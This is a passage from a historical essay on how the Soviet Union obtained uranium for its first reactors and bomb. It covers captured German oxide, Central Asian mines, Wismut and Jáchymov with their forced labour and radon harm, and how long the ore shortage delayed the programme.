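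The disagreement matters because a thorough search that found nothing would have given geologists some reason to think the ore was not there. Shamberg's other details suggest that they could not search thoroughly. On 2 April 1945 the uranium mines had only 565 workers, including the builders. The mines had no roads or housing, and donkeys and occasionally camels carried ore down the mountain paths of the Pamirs.

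In December 1944 the State Defense Committee put the NKVD, the secret police, which also ran the labour camps, in charge of uranium. Its chief, Lavrenty Beria, had argued that the previous managers were ineffective. In the spring of 1945 the NKVD counted 430 tonnes of ore. If that ore was no richer than what Central Asian miners dug the following year, it would have yielded less than 200 kilograms of uranium.

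The project had a little more uranium in processed form. In May 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed its research, had 7 tonnes of uranium oxide at his Moscow laboratory, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The oxide contained about 6 tonnes of uranium, 13 per cent of what F-1 needed. Soviet buyers had also obtained 10 kilograms of metal and 300 kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States in 1943, under the Lend-Lease aid programme. American officials at first refused the order because uranium was on a list of critical materials. Groves had it approved because he thought that a refusal would reveal something about his own project and that he might be able to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

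### Uranium oxide from Germany

A much larger supply was in Germany. A search group under Avraamy Zavenyagin, Beria's deputy, reached Berlin on 3 May 1945, with physicists dressed as NKVD colonels. In total, nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany, while the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had a staff of fewer than 100. Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have nearly stopped for two months.

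One team went to the Auergesellschaft plant at Oranienburg, which American bombers had attacked in March to keep it from the Soviet Union. Despite the damage, the team found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure uranium oxide and the technical specifications.

Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, did not know about this and went looking on their own. At a factory in the Grunau district of Berlin, a young bookkeeper pointed them to a building where uranium experiments had been done. The factory's records showed that a firm called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not where. They had the head of the firm's Belgian office arrested, and when he would not talk, they handed him to SMERSH, Soviet military counter-intelligence. By morning he had named a town, Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The physicists tried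 nine before they reached Neustadt-Glewe, where a tannery was storing more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide for another company, in barrels next to its own barrels of lead.

The total is less certain. In 1946 Kurchatov wrote that the teams had brought back 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other uranium compounds. Oleynikov thinks this figure agrees with the finds at Oranienburg and Neustadt-Glewe, but those two come to only a little over 200 tonnes. The rest may have been less pure or come from smaller finds. Shamberg mentions only about 100 tonnes, which appears to be one of the two large finds reported as the total.

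The difference between 200 and 300 tonnes affects whether there was enough uranium for the first two reactors. Ichikawa gives their combined requirement as about 150 tonnes, while Oleynikov gives 46 tonnes for F-1 and 150 for the A reactor, or 196 in all. If Kurchatov's 300 tonnes were all oxide, they contained about 255 tonnes of uranium, enough for both reactors on either figure. Two hundred tonnes of oxide would have contained about 170, enough on Ichikawa's figure but not on Oleynikov's. These calculations ignore losses in turning oxide into pure metal.

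The 100 tonnes of captured oxide would have covered F-1's load nearly twice. Ichikawa writes that by the end of 1946, uranium from Soviet ore still came to less than half of what F-1 needed. The rest had to come from abroad. The captured oxide may have supplied nearly all of the load, because Shamberg reports that Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal made the F-1 blocks from German uranium and that there was not enough metal from Soviet ore. The plant produced the metal between June and November 1946, just before the reactor started. According to Khariton, Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the project a year.

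The oxide that Khariton and Kikoin found was what Western teams had missed when they cleared out Stassfurt a few weeks earlier.

### Combine No. 6

The captured oxide could start the reactors but not supply an arsenal, so the NKVD built Combine No. 6, a group of mines and processing plants in Central Asia under one management. Shamberg dates its founding to 15 May 1945. Ichikawa gives 1946, which must be a slip, because he also writes that the combine moved to the new agency in charge of the bomb in October 1945.

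The combine's budget for construction and operations was 196 million roubles in 1946 and 249 million in 1947. In the first quarter of 1946 it received 12 million roubles, more than any other plant in the programme. The works in the Urals that would make the plutonium received 10 million. Officials had sent out 90 prospecting parties in 1945. The number later rose to 245, and they produced the estimate of 1,400 tonnes in reserves.

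The combine's workforce grew faster than the budget. In April 1947 the combine employed 9,897 people, almost a quarter of everyone working for the bomb agency. At the end of 1948 it had more than 10,000, while the plutonium works had 5,070. The combine had 21,120 people by October 1949 and 32,039 by 1951, working in eleven mines and eight chemical plants.

The NKVD used prisoners from its labour camps to build the combine and work in the mines and mills. Groves had conceded to the senators that forced workers could do plain physical work, and the NKVD controlled the largest number of them in the country.

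The mining damaged the miners' health. Ichikawa draws on the memoirs of Angelina Guskova, a doctor who treated radiation sickness in the Soviet atomic industry from its early years. Radon, a radioactive gas released as uranium decays, collected in the tunnels, and monthly doses often exceeded the international limits of the time. Managers improved ventilation and drilling in 1948–49, which reportedly cut the dust to a tenth of its earlier level, but it fell below the Soviet limit only in 1959. Conditions also became much worse at Elektrostal when workers switched from the captured oxide to low-grade Soviet ore.

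### What the ore yielded in 1946

In December 1946 the ore from Taboshar and the other Central Asian mines held 0.07 per cent uranium on average. Combine No. 6 dug 18,000 tonnes of ore that year, which at this grade contained 12.6 tonnes of uranium. According to Ichikawa, Soviet mills recovered 56 per cent of the uranium on average, which would yield 7.1 tonnes, close to the reported output of 7 tonnes.

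The combine had to dig and process about 2,570 tonnes of rock for each tonne of uranium, while American refiners needed only about 9 tonnes of Congo ore. Once purified, the Soviet oxide was as good for a reactor as any other, but each tonne took nearly 300 times as much digging and crushing, and far more acid or other chemicals.

Ichikawa's figures for the mines in Ukraine and the North Caucasus do not fit together so well.

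| 1946 | Ore mined | Reported grade (uranium) | Uranium in the ore at that grade | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine No. 6, Central Asia | 18,000 t | 0.07% | 12.6 t | 7 t |
| Ukraine and North Caucasus | 13,500 t | 0.05% | 6.75 t | 13.4 t |

The reported uranium output of the Ukrainian and Caucasian mines is twice what their ore would have contained at a grade of 0.05 per cent. Most likely, that grade applies to only part of the ore, since it is an average for two Ukrainian mines, Pervomaisk and Zheltorechenskoye, while the output also includes the Caucasus. To yield 13.4 tonnes at 56 per cent recovery, the ore as a whole would have had to average about 0.18 per cent. If half of it came from the Caucasus, that half would have needed a grade of about 0.3 per cent.

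Another of Ichikawa's figures gives this explanation some support. He reports that the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tonnes of uranium in 1946, of which 62 came from abroad. The remaining 38.8 tonnes were domestic, almost twice the 20.4 tonnes that the two groups of mines reportedly produced. If 38.8 tonnes was the uranium in the ore and 20.4 tonnes was the amount the mills extracted, the recovery was 53 per cent, close to the average, and the Ukrainian and Caucasian ore was richer than 0.05 per cent. But this is only an inference from the figures, and an error in one of the original documents could also explain the mismatch.

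Soviet mines produced far too little uranium for the first two reactors, which needed 150 tonnes. At 1946 output, Combine No. 6 would have taken more than 21 years to supply that much, and all the Soviet mines together more than seven. A Western analyst who had seen these figures could reasonably have expected a long US monopoly, assuming that the Soviet Union found no uranium elsewhere and did not expand its mines.

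American analysts also estimated the Soviet uranium stock about correctly. The captured 300 tonnes, Kurchatov's 7 tonnes and the uranium obtained in 1946 total at most about 430 tonnes, counted as oxide. The American report of June 1947, written after another five months of mining, estimated that 514 tons of oxide were already available.

### Where the ore was, and how much

Accounts differ on where the Soviet Union was mining and how rich the ore was. Steury, following Ziegler, places the usable deposits of 1946 in the Urals and says Soviet ore often held as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Ichikawa's sources place the mines in Central Asia, Ukraine and the North Caucasus, with ore 14 to 40 times poorer than Steury describes.

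Soviet government geologists agree with Ichikawa on the location. *USSR Uranium Raw Material Base* (Laverov, Velichkin and colleagues, 1993), an American government translation of a Soviet delegation's 1991 report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that geologists had identified the same three regions before 1950. It dates a uranium region beyond the Urals to the 1970s and 1980s. The first plutonium reactor and the first enrichment plant were in the Urals, so someone may have confused where the uranium was used with where it was mined. The grade of 1 to 2 per cent fairly describes the old radium ore from Tiuia-Muiun, but that mine had been shut since 1936. Steury's figures make the Soviet uranium supply look considerably better than it was.

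The same delegation's totals show that the 1947 reserve estimate was far below what was in the ground. Laverov and colleagues put the uranium of the Central Asian region at 20,000 tonnes, Krivoy Rog at 35,900 and Stavropol at about 5,000. Together that is some 61,000 tonnes, more than 40 times the 1,400 that Soviet officials had counted. Geologists found some of it only after 1950, and much of it was poor ore. But miners had taken out most of it by 1991, so it was usable if the state was willing to pay. Most deposits were small. Of the 55 that geologists found between 1943 and 1955, 39 were in the smallest class, and officials had struck ten off the register by 1955.

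Soviet geologists needed better instruments to find more uranium. Until 1950, Ichikawa writes, they found it mainly by testing iron ore for radioactivity. During the 1950s they mounted radiation detectors on trains, aircraft and helicopters and found one deposit after another in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. They were routinely finding uranium from the air within about ten years of Groves's doubts about the method.

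Rich ore took longer to find. A few blocks near Lake Balkhash held more than 10 per cent uranium, but Mellor dates the first rich and secure Soviet source to 1963, in the Transbaikal region of Siberia. Its mines opened only in 1968. Groves said in December 1945 that there was no evidence of rich ore in the Soviet Union, and Soviet geologists had none either.

Soviet mines produced 28 times as much uranium in 1953 as in 1946, but much of that growth came too late for the 1949 bomb. According to Guskova, until 1950 Eastern Europe sometimes supplied three or four times as much uranium as Soviet mines did. The American estimate in July 1949 that about four-fifths of Soviet uranium came from outside the country was close to the truth.

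## Soviet uranium mining in East Germany and Czechoslovakia

Most of the uranium that the Soviet Union obtained between 1946 and 1950 came from the Ore Mountains, which run along the border between Saxony and Bohemia. The Red Army occupied the Saxon side. On the Bohemian side, the Czechoslovak government agreed by treaty to hand over nearly all its ore, but Soviet soldiers had moved into the mines at Jáchymov three months earlier.

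### The occupation lines of 1945

American troops reached much of this region first. In April 1945 they took Thuringia and western Saxony, which the Allies had already assigned to the Soviet zone, and they handed both over at the start of July. For several weeks after the German surrender, neither army occupied the district around Schwarzenberg and Aue in the Ore Mountains, where Soviet geologists would soon find much of their uranium. That spring a Western team trucked away the uranium stored in a warehouse at Stassfurt before the Red Army arrived, but nobody on the Western side seems to have suspected how much more was in the ground.

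Jáchymov was just on the Soviet side of the American line in Bohemia, which ran through Karlovy Vary, Plzeň and České Budějovice. The war had barely touched its mines. In February 1945 they had 245 workers, including 115 Soviet prisoners of war, according to Hakl's history of the Czechoslovak uranium industry, *Vznik a vývoj uranového průmyslu v Československu v letech 1945-1960* (2021). The Czechoslovak state took over the mines in June. Then some sixty Red Army soldiers occupied them without telling the government in Prague, and let in only people with a pass from the Soviet staff in Karlovy Vary. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* dates the occupation to August, after Hiroshima had persuaded Stalin to match the American bomb.

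On 26 August a Soviet delegation arrived with Colonel Semyon Alexandrov, a geologist and the chief engineer of the NKVD's uranium directorate. He spent two days looking over the mines, requested samples and asked whether any foreigners had visited. The Czechoslovak defence and foreign ministries did not know how to respond. The prime minister, Zdeněk Fierlinger, advised them to do nothing about further visits.

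### The agreement of 23 November 1945

Talks about the ore began in Prague the same month under the code name Chalupa ("cottage"). Fierlinger negotiated for Czechoslovakia with the knowledge of President Edvard Beneš. He brought in the ministers most concerned only in September and the full cabinet in November.

Under the Czechoslovak draft agreement, the state would own and run the mines and the Soviet Union would buy a quantity agreed in advance, which Hakl gives as half the output. The Soviet draft proposed a jointly owned company with the right to prospect the whole country, and all the uranium would go to the Soviet Union. According to Tomek's *Československý uran 1945*, Moscow also wanted to count German wartime investment in the mines as part of its own contribution.

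When the Soviet side presented its draft on 26 September, Alexandrov said that Jáchymov's reserves looked fairly small but that uranium was important for making an atomic bomb. He said the Americans had declared that only they would make one, and that the Soviet Union wanted to make one too.

The Czechoslovak ministers refused the joint company. They were about to nationalise much of the country's industry, and a Soviet shareholding would have given other foreign investors a precedent to cite. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, kept pressing for the company in October. Fierlinger then warned that he would have to tell the whole cabinet, whose debate might delay or wreck the agreement. Molotov gave way on 4 November, probably in part because of this threat.

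Moscow still wanted the right to all the ore for thirty years. Beneš objected to the length and insisted on keeping some ore at home, and the two sides settled on twenty years, with Czechoslovakia keeping up to 10 per cent for the first five. Fierlinger won over Beneš and the deputy prime ministers partly by suggesting that Moscow would support Czechoslovak claims to land along the Polish border, which it never did.

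On 23 November the cabinet approved the agreement, and about three hours later the trade minister, Hubert Ripka, and the Soviet negotiator, Ivan Bakulin, signed it. Parliament never voted on it. The cabinet had approved a protocol with two clauses, but the one Ripka signed had four, and one of the new clauses made the whole agreement strictly confidential. The agreement mentions "radium and other radioactive elements" but does not name uranium.

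A commission of two Czechoslovak and two Soviet members would plan the mining, and both sides had to agree to every decision. The price would cover production costs plus a "normal" profit, which the two governments fixed at 15 per cent in 1949. Soviet specialists would serve as technical director and chief engineer.

Zeman points out that these terms resemble those the Trust obtained from Belgium in 1944, and suggests that Moscow may have copied them, since its spies had reported on the Manhattan Project in detail. This is possible, but any buyer who wanted all of a mine's output for many years would have asked for much the same. The Soviet terms gave the buyer more power over the mine, however. Union Minière ran Shinkolobwe itself, whereas Soviet engineers held the main technical posts at Jáchymov, and one Soviet commissioner refused to let Czechoslovakia keep even its 10 per cent.

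Historians do not all agree on when Czechoslovakia signed its uranium agreement with the Soviet Union. Loewe-Hannatzsch (2020), in *Umweltpolitik im Uranerzbergbau der SAG/SDAG Wismut in der DDR*, writes that the Czechoslovak government in exile signed over the uranium in March 1945. Ichikawa's account adequately explains the discrepancy. He writes that the Soviet Union proposed a secret supply agreement that month and the two governments signed one in November.

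Czechoslovakia's foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, soon came close to revealing the secret treaty. On 17 January 1946 he told the United Nations in London that he hoped "not a single part of uranium produced in Czechoslovakia" would be used for mass destruction. A scientist in the delegation who did not know about the treaty had suggested the passage. Reuters added that Masaryk favoured international inspection of the mines. The leading ministers in Prague were alarmed, and a deputy assured the Soviet ambassador that Masaryk had not spoken for the government. Hakl thinks it more likely that Masaryk believed his remarks were consistent with the two-clause protocol the cabinet had approved. Zeman thinks he knew about the treaty but did not grasp its political significance.

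Two months later Hambro came to Prague on business for his family's bank and asked whether he could export uranium from Jáchymov. Czech officials told him that shipping the ore would overload the railways, that they would process it at home for radium, and that none was going abroad. Hambro thought the railway explanation was an excuse. That year the British learned that ore was being sent to Elektrostal.

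Czechoslovak politicians had a harder time learning of the treaty that gave the Soviets use of the country's uranium mines. Ivo Duchacek, who chaired parliament's foreign relations committee, discovered it by accident shortly before the communists seized power in February 1948. He made it public after fleeing the country, as the Wanganui Chronicle's *Russians Granted Use Of Uranium Mines By Czechs* (1948) reported.

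### Wismut

The Soviet Union needed no treaty to search for uranium in Saxony. On 14 September 1945 it set up a Saxon unit to explore around Schneeberg and Johanngeorgenstadt, according to the chronology kept by Wismut, the state-owned company that now cleans up the old mines. Geologists expected little. Zeman writes that nobody yet knew Saxony had the richest uranium deposits in Europe, and that Jáchymov's fame drew attention to the Czechoslovak side of the mountains. НП «Висмутяне»'s *Уран для мира* (2014), a history compiled by Wismut's Soviet veterans, credits Alexandrov with the decisive part in the Saxon discoveries and says that they contradicted accepted opinion.

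Miners brought up the first few tons at Johanngeorgenstadt and Oberschlema in April 1946. In July the Soviet authorities put the work under a Saxon Mining Administration in Aue, with its headquarters in Moscow. On 10 May 1947 they took over the German mining companies as reparations, and in July they registered a Soviet company named Wismut. The name is German for bismuth, a metal that occurs in the same veins, and did not reveal that the company mined uranium.

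Wismut sent its uranium to the Soviet Union as part of Germany's reparations. Its managers answered only to Moscow, while at Jáchymov the Soviet side had to argue about prices and plans with the Czechoslovak government. In 1948 the managers at Jáchymov could not agree on the year's accounts. Zeman takes the rapid growth of the Saxon mines as a sign that the Soviet Union preferred to mine where the Red Army was in charge, but Saxony also turned out to have more ore.

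### How much each country supplied

The table gives uranium metal in tonnes. The Czechoslovak figures come from Hakl and include uranium from old dumps and stocks as well as newly mined uranium.

| Year | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union | Total from all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | – | 31 | – | – |
| 1946 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 101 |
| 1947 | 150 | 60 | – | – |
| 1948 | 321 | 103 | – | – |
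| 1949 | 768 | at least 93 | – | – |
| 1950 | about 1,220 | 281 | – | about 2,080 |
| 1946–50 | 2,479 | at least 555 | 1,072 | – |

НП «Висмутяне» gives the five-year totals for East Germany and for Soviet mines. The German figure for 1950 is the five-year total minus the other four years. The table leaves out Poland, which began supplying uranium in 1947, and Bulgaria.

Saxony and Czechoslovakia supplied 35 of the 62 tonnes of uranium that the Soviet Union obtained from abroad in 1946. The other 27 most likely came from the Bulgarian mine at Bukhovo, which Stalin's State Defense Committee had put under Soviet control in January 1945.

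Ichikawa reports that Czechoslovakia had supplied 102 tonnes of uranium by 1949, including 84.1 tonnes in 1949 itself. These figures almost certainly belong to 1948, for which Hakl gives 84.2 tonnes mined plus 18.6 tonnes from the dumps, for a total of 102.7. Hakl's table also contains an error, since it lists 281.3 tonnes for both 1949 and 1950, although the plan for 1949 was only 126.

Ichikawa also reports that the Soviet Union mined 2,080.7 tonnes of uranium ore in 1950. The figure makes sense as the uranium contained in ore from the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Bulgaria combined. It can't be the weight of the ore itself, because Combine No. 6 alone had dug nearly nine times as much in 1946. East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied about 1,500 tonnes of the uranium, leaving some 580 for the other three countries.

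Saxony and Bohemia supplied about equal amounts of uranium in 1946. In 1947 the German mines produced two and a half times as much as the Czechoslovak mines, and by 1949 up to eight times as much. Nuclear Risks' *Wismut region, Germany*, from a campaign group, gives 145 tonnes for 1947 and more than 1,000 for 1950, which agrees with the table. Over the five years East Germany supplied more than twice as much as the Soviet Union's own mines. In 1949 it produced more than twice what American analysts thought Saxony was producing that summer.

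### Old shafts and poor ore

People had mined silver in the Ore Mountains since the Middle Ages, whereas prospectors in Central Asia had to start from bare mountainsides. The old shafts and tunnels gave Soviet geologists access to the uranium veins, which formed when hot water rose through cracks near the granite and left metals behind. The spoil heaps also contained discarded uranium. Of the 31 tonnes that Czechoslovakia produced in 1945, all but one came from dumps and existing stocks. During the treaty talks, the Czechoslovak government handed over the uranium it had stored at Příbram as a gesture of goodwill.

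East German and Czechoslovak ore was modestly richer than Soviet ore. Ichikawa gives an average of 0.15 per cent uranium for East German ore in 1948 and 0.14 per cent for Jáchymov in 1946, against 0.05 to 0.07 per cent at Soviet mines. By Congolese standards, all of it was waste. A tonne of Saxon uranium took at least 670 tonnes of ore, and the 768 tonnes produced in 1949 took more than half a million. As miners used up the better veins, the company worked ore with as little as 0.02 per cent.

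Sorting made the ore much easier to transport. The CIA's *U-238 Content of Pitchblende in Ore Mountains Estimated at 1,500 Tons* describes the method at Jáchymov as very primitive. Workers checked the rock with radiation detectors, crushed the radioactive pieces and separated the uranium mineral by flotation, in which the mineral floats off and the waste sinks. Sorting accounts for the small number of freight cars that the British heard about in 1946. Those cars could have carried all 18 tonnes of that year's uranium if sorting had raised the ore's uranium content to about 5 per cent.

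The ore was only two or three times richer than Soviet ore, so location and labour must explain much of the growth. Unlike the mines of Central Asia, the Ore Mountains mines were near railways and towns, in one of the most densely populated parts of Europe.

### Who did the digging

Czechoslovakia had just expelled most of its German population and lost almost a quarter of its people, and it did not have enough miners. The Soviets offered to send about 53,000 Soviet citizens to Jáchymov for long stays. Fierlinger and his colleagues had conceded a great deal over the ore, but the government refused this offer because so many foreigners in one district might have become a national minority.

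German prisoners of war made up for the shortage of workers, accounting for 3,563 of the 7,966 employees at the Jáchymov enterprise in 1948. The authorities also brought in from other parts of the country up to 5,000 Germans who had escaped expulsion, over the protests of their employers. A recruiting drive offered higher wages, cheap housing and extra food, but between 1949 and 1952 it brought in only a fifth of the workers the mines needed.

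International rules forbade the forced labour of prisoners of war from 1949, so the government turned to convicts. The first 209 arrived in March 1949. In October the interior ministry worried about keeping political prisoners, whom it called the "most terrible criminals", so close to the western border, and officials agreed to limit them to a third of the convicts. By January 1950 there were 3,980 convicts, and about two-fifths of them were political prisoners.

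Adding workers and money did not always raise output as much as Moscow demanded. In October 1947 the Soviet side demanded that Czechoslovakia triple its output the following year. Planners estimated that this would cost 1,156 million crowns, about seven times the planned budget. Moscow was to cover the difference with an interest-free loan that Czechoslovakia would repay in uranium. Output in 1948 rose by about 70 per cent.

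East German labour offices drafted workers for the uranium mines until 1949, though the country did not send convicts there. The CIA's *Information on Uranium Mining in East Germany* includes an account by a dispatcher at a shaft near Annaberg who had been assigned to the mines. He estimated that about 500 people worked each shift there. They brought up at least 160 cars of rock per shift.

Estimates of Wismut's workforce range from 40,000 to about 200,000. НП «Висмутяне» gives 198,000 German workers in 1950, and Wismut's chronology gives a peak of about 200,000 employees in 1950–51. Ichikawa says East Germany never had more than 40,000 uranium miners. Nuclear Risks says more than 40,000 people were forced to work in the mines, a figure that apparently excludes other workers.

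Wismut's *State within the GDR state* could reconcile most of these figures. From the mid-1950s, the company kept a permanent workforce of about 45,000 for more than thirty years, and Ichikawa's figure fits that period much better than the rush of 1950. The high figures are harder to check. They may count everyone who worked for Wismut during the year rather than those employed on a given day, and they may come from the same company records. If they are right, Wismut produced about 6 kilograms of uranium per worker in 1950, half of what Jáchymov produced per worker in 1948.

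Ichikawa gives 140,000 miners at 28 mines in Czechoslovakia in 1949, which must be ten times too high. The mining enterprise had fewer than 8,000 employees the year before, and the most modest plan for 1949–53 called for about 14,500. His figure of 56,800 for 1953 is plausible, since it nearly equals the workforce in the most ambitious plan.

### Dust and radon

The doctor Angelina Guskova visited Wismut in 1957 and found it grimmer than the Soviet mines. According to Ichikawa's summary of what she saw, the tunnels were narrow and badly finished, the ventilation was weak, and fires were frequent. The air was very damp, and temperatures underground reached 70 degrees Celsius. There were too few machines, so men did heavy work in cramped positions.

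Many of the miners developed silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. Guskova dated 80 per cent of the cases to 1949–51, when managers sacrificed working conditions to raise output. Silicosis often takes years to appear, so she may have meant the years when the men breathed the dust. Ichikawa thinks radioactive dust was the likely cause, but drilling hard rock releases fine quartz dust, which causes silicosis whether or not it is radioactive.

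Radon decays into radioactive particles that lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer many years later. According to Nuclear Risks' *Jáchymov, Czech Republic*, a large number of the miners there developed lung cancer, many of them forced labourers. The price of the uranium mined in 1949 and 1950 did not reflect this harm, and neither government had to pay for it at the time.

### An estimate of 1,600 tonnes

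Soviet officials also misjudged how much uranium these countries had. Ichikawa quotes a Soviet estimate that put reserves at 1,600 tonnes in East Germany, 465 in Czechoslovakia, 90 in Bulgaria and 45 in Poland. By the time mining ended in 1990, Wismut had produced 216,350 tonnes, about 135 times the estimate for East Germany.

He does not date the estimate. He takes it from a volume of Russian documents that he otherwise uses for events from 1950 to 1953, and the nearest pages he cites hold figures for 1950 and early 1951, so it probably dates from about 1951. By then Wismut had already delivered nearly 2,500 tonnes, so the 1,600 must refer to what was still in the ground. At the 1950 rate, the company would have mined it all in sixteen months. At the 1951 rate of 527 tonnes a year, Czechoslovakia's reserves of 465 tonnes would have lasted less than a year.

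Other estimates were similar. Tomek reports that Soviet experts first put Jáchymov at about 1,000 tonnes and Niederschlema, in Saxony, at about twice that. The CIA's report gives 1,500 tons for the entire Ore Mountains. In July 1949, American analysts said Saxony's uranium would run out in about a year. They were too pessimistic, but about eighteen months later, Soviet geologists with full access to the mines still counted only a little over a year's supply.

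In a vein deposit, reserves cover only the ore that tunnels and boreholes have reached, so the 1,600-tonne figure may have been a careful record of what Wismut had found. Much of the rest was in places nobody had properly explored. Ichikawa lists four deposits in Eastern Europe with more than 20,000 tonnes each: Niederschlema, Příbram, and Schmirchau and Paitzdorf, both near Ronneburg in Thuringia. *Uranium mining in Thuringia and Saxony* explains that the Ronneburg uranium is in slate and limestone instead of veins. The old silver miners had left no shafts to lead anyone to it. American troops had occupied that part of Thuringia in the spring of 1945.

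The total depends on the stage at which the uranium is counted. The WISE Uranium Project puts the uranium in all the ore Wismut mined at 251,000 tonnes. Wismut's own figure is lower because it allows for processing losses. НП «Висмутяне» gives 231,000 tonnes. All of these totals are more than 130 times the estimate.

The mistake did Soviet planners little harm. They needed enough ore for the next year or two, and the geologists kept finding it.

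## How far the ore shortage delayed the Soviet bomb, and why it did not last

The Soviet Union was short of uranium in the 1940s, but that does not show that the scarcity premise was right. A country has a shortage when its mines and mills cannot currently produce as much as it needs, which it can fix by opening more mines, whereas it faces scarcity when it cannot get enough ore at any price it would pay. A shortage could delay a Soviet bomb by months or a few years, but only scarcity could have protected an American monopoly for decades.

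### Waiting for the first reactor loads

Stalin apparently thought the date of the bomb depended on uranium. In a memoir quoted by Shamberg, Colonel B. N. Chirkov, the first director of Combine No. 6, recalled that when he got the job, Stalin told him that the Americans expected the Soviet Union to need 10 to 15 years to build a bomb and had based their strategy on that estimate. Stalin wanted one in about five years, and Kurchatov had assured the leadership that this was realistic if he could get uranium. Chirkov was writing with hindsight about his own importance, but the project's early figures are consistent with his account.

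According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov had 700 grams of uranium powder when he asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for a production reactor. In May 1943 a converted works in Central Asia was producing four tonnes of concentrate a year. The concentrate was 40 per cent uranium, which gave 1.6 tonnes of uranium a year, so producing 200 tonnes would have taken 125 years. In July the government planned to send 450 students to work at the mine during their summer holidays, but this did not help much.

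A reactor moderated with heavy water would have needed roughly 10 to 15 tonnes of uranium, compared with 150 for one using graphite. But the Soviet Union had little heavy water either, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Soviet physicists set up a laboratory for heavy-water reactors in December 1945 but did not complete their first experimental one until April 1949, so this approach could not save them time.

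The shortage also affected which type of bomb the Soviets built first. Medvedev writes that Kurchatov chose plutonium over uranium-235 partly because it seemed to require less uranium. A reactor lowered the uranium-235 content of its fuel only from 0.71 to 0.69 per cent, so after chemists had removed the plutonium, the enrichment plant in the Urals could reuse the uranium.

Uranium clearly held up F-1. A Moscow factory could make sufficiently pure graphite by August 1945, but Elektrostal did not finish the uranium metal until November 1946. Kurchatov started the reactor the next month with 45 tonnes of it. Even with the German oxide, making the metal was difficult. Oleynikov reports that in November some uranium blocks contained nearly 100 times the permitted level of boron. Investigators blamed a batch of graphite used in casting, but Riehl thought the boron had come from Germany, where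 Soviet officers had swept up oxide from the floor of a shed that once held boric acid.

It is less clear that the A reactor had to wait for uranium. Medvedev says that Combine No. 6 could not meet the reactor's needs in 1948 and that most of its load came from the captured stock and from Czechoslovak and German mines. But this does not show whether the builders were ready before the uranium arrived. Engineers had begun designing the reactor in March 1946, and about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, worked on the surrounding plutonium complex in 1947–48. By the end of 1947, the Soviet Union had obtained at least two and a half times as much uranium as its first two reactors needed, including the captured oxide. Some of it was still unrefined, but by then construction was probably a greater constraint than uranium supply.

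### From the reactor to the test

The A reactor reached its full design power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948, fourteen months before the test. At that power a reactor of this kind makes roughly 100 grams of plutonium a day, so two months of steady running would have produced enough for a Nagasaki-type bomb.

After several breakdowns, operators shut the reactor down in January 1949 for major repairs and restarted it at the end of March. A. K. Kruglov's book describes start-up problems at both this reactor and the enrichment plant, according to Holloway's (2004) review, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

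Separating the plutonium and making it into a bomb core also took time, and extra ore would not have speeded up either step. The chemical plant opened at the end of 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949. For each tonne of irradiated uranium, it used 11.6 tonnes of nitric acid, 11 tonnes of sodium acetate and about 2,000 tonnes of cooling water, and recovered only about 100 grams of plutonium. Metallurgists made their first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams, in April and had the two halves of the core ready in early August.

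Spying saved the Soviet programme time on design but could not supply the 150 tonnes of uranium it needed. In July 1943 Kurchatov was already reviewing stolen American reports, including 29 on graphite reactors and 55 on uranium chemistry, some of which explained how to make pure metal. By shortening the rest of the work, spying probably made the ore shortage matter more, since a slower programme would have given the mines longer to catch up. For the same reason, adding the years saved by spying to the years saved by captured uranium would not give the total time saved.

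### Without the captured oxide

The best-known estimate comes from Kurchatov, who, according to Khariton, said the German uranium saved the Soviet programme a year. Oleynikov says that "German resources" saved up to five years, but he includes German scientists, laboratory instruments, electronics and pure calcium, so his figure is of little use for estimating the effect of the ore shortage. He also thinks the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without German material, probably within ten years. He takes that limit from American intelligence, a poor authority here because its forecasts were wrong, and he gives no schedule for either figure. Mellor says only that the lack of uranium stalled the programme in the first few years after the war, "but not for long".

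Deliveries provide a rough check on Kurchatov's year. The table below shows the total uranium the Soviet Union had obtained by the end of each year, using Shamberg's figures for Combine No. 6 and Eastern Europe. F-1 needed about 45 tonnes, and the two reactors together needed between 150 and 196 tonnes.

| Tonnes of uranium, running total | End of 1946 | End of 1947 | End of 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|
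| Soviet mines only | 20 | 86 | 222 |
| Soviet mines and Eastern Europe | 80 | 355 | 938 |
| Soviet mines and captured oxide | 190–275 | 256–341 | 392–477 |

The totals for 1947 and 1948 are somewhat too low, because they leave out whatever Ukraine and the North Caucasus produced after 1946.

They also depend on whether the 66 tonnes that Combine No. 6 produced in 1947 were uranium, as Shamberg says, or concentrate, as Medvedev says, which would hold only about 25 tonnes of uranium. Shamberg's reading fits the ore figures better. At 0.07 per cent uranium, the 176,600 tonnes of ore processed that year held about 124 tonnes of the metal. Producing 66 tonnes would mean that the mills recovered just over half of it, close to their usual 56 per cent, whereas 25 tonnes would be only a fifth.

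If Western teams had found the oxide first and taken it away, as they did at Stassfurt, and nothing else had changed, Soviet officials would still have had about 80 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1946, more than enough for F-1. But most of it would have been in ore, and Elektrostal did not open its workshop for rich imported ore until the first half of 1947. The factory had taken six months to make F-1's metal even from fairly pure oxide. F-1 would probably have started in the second half of 1947, six months to a year later than it did.

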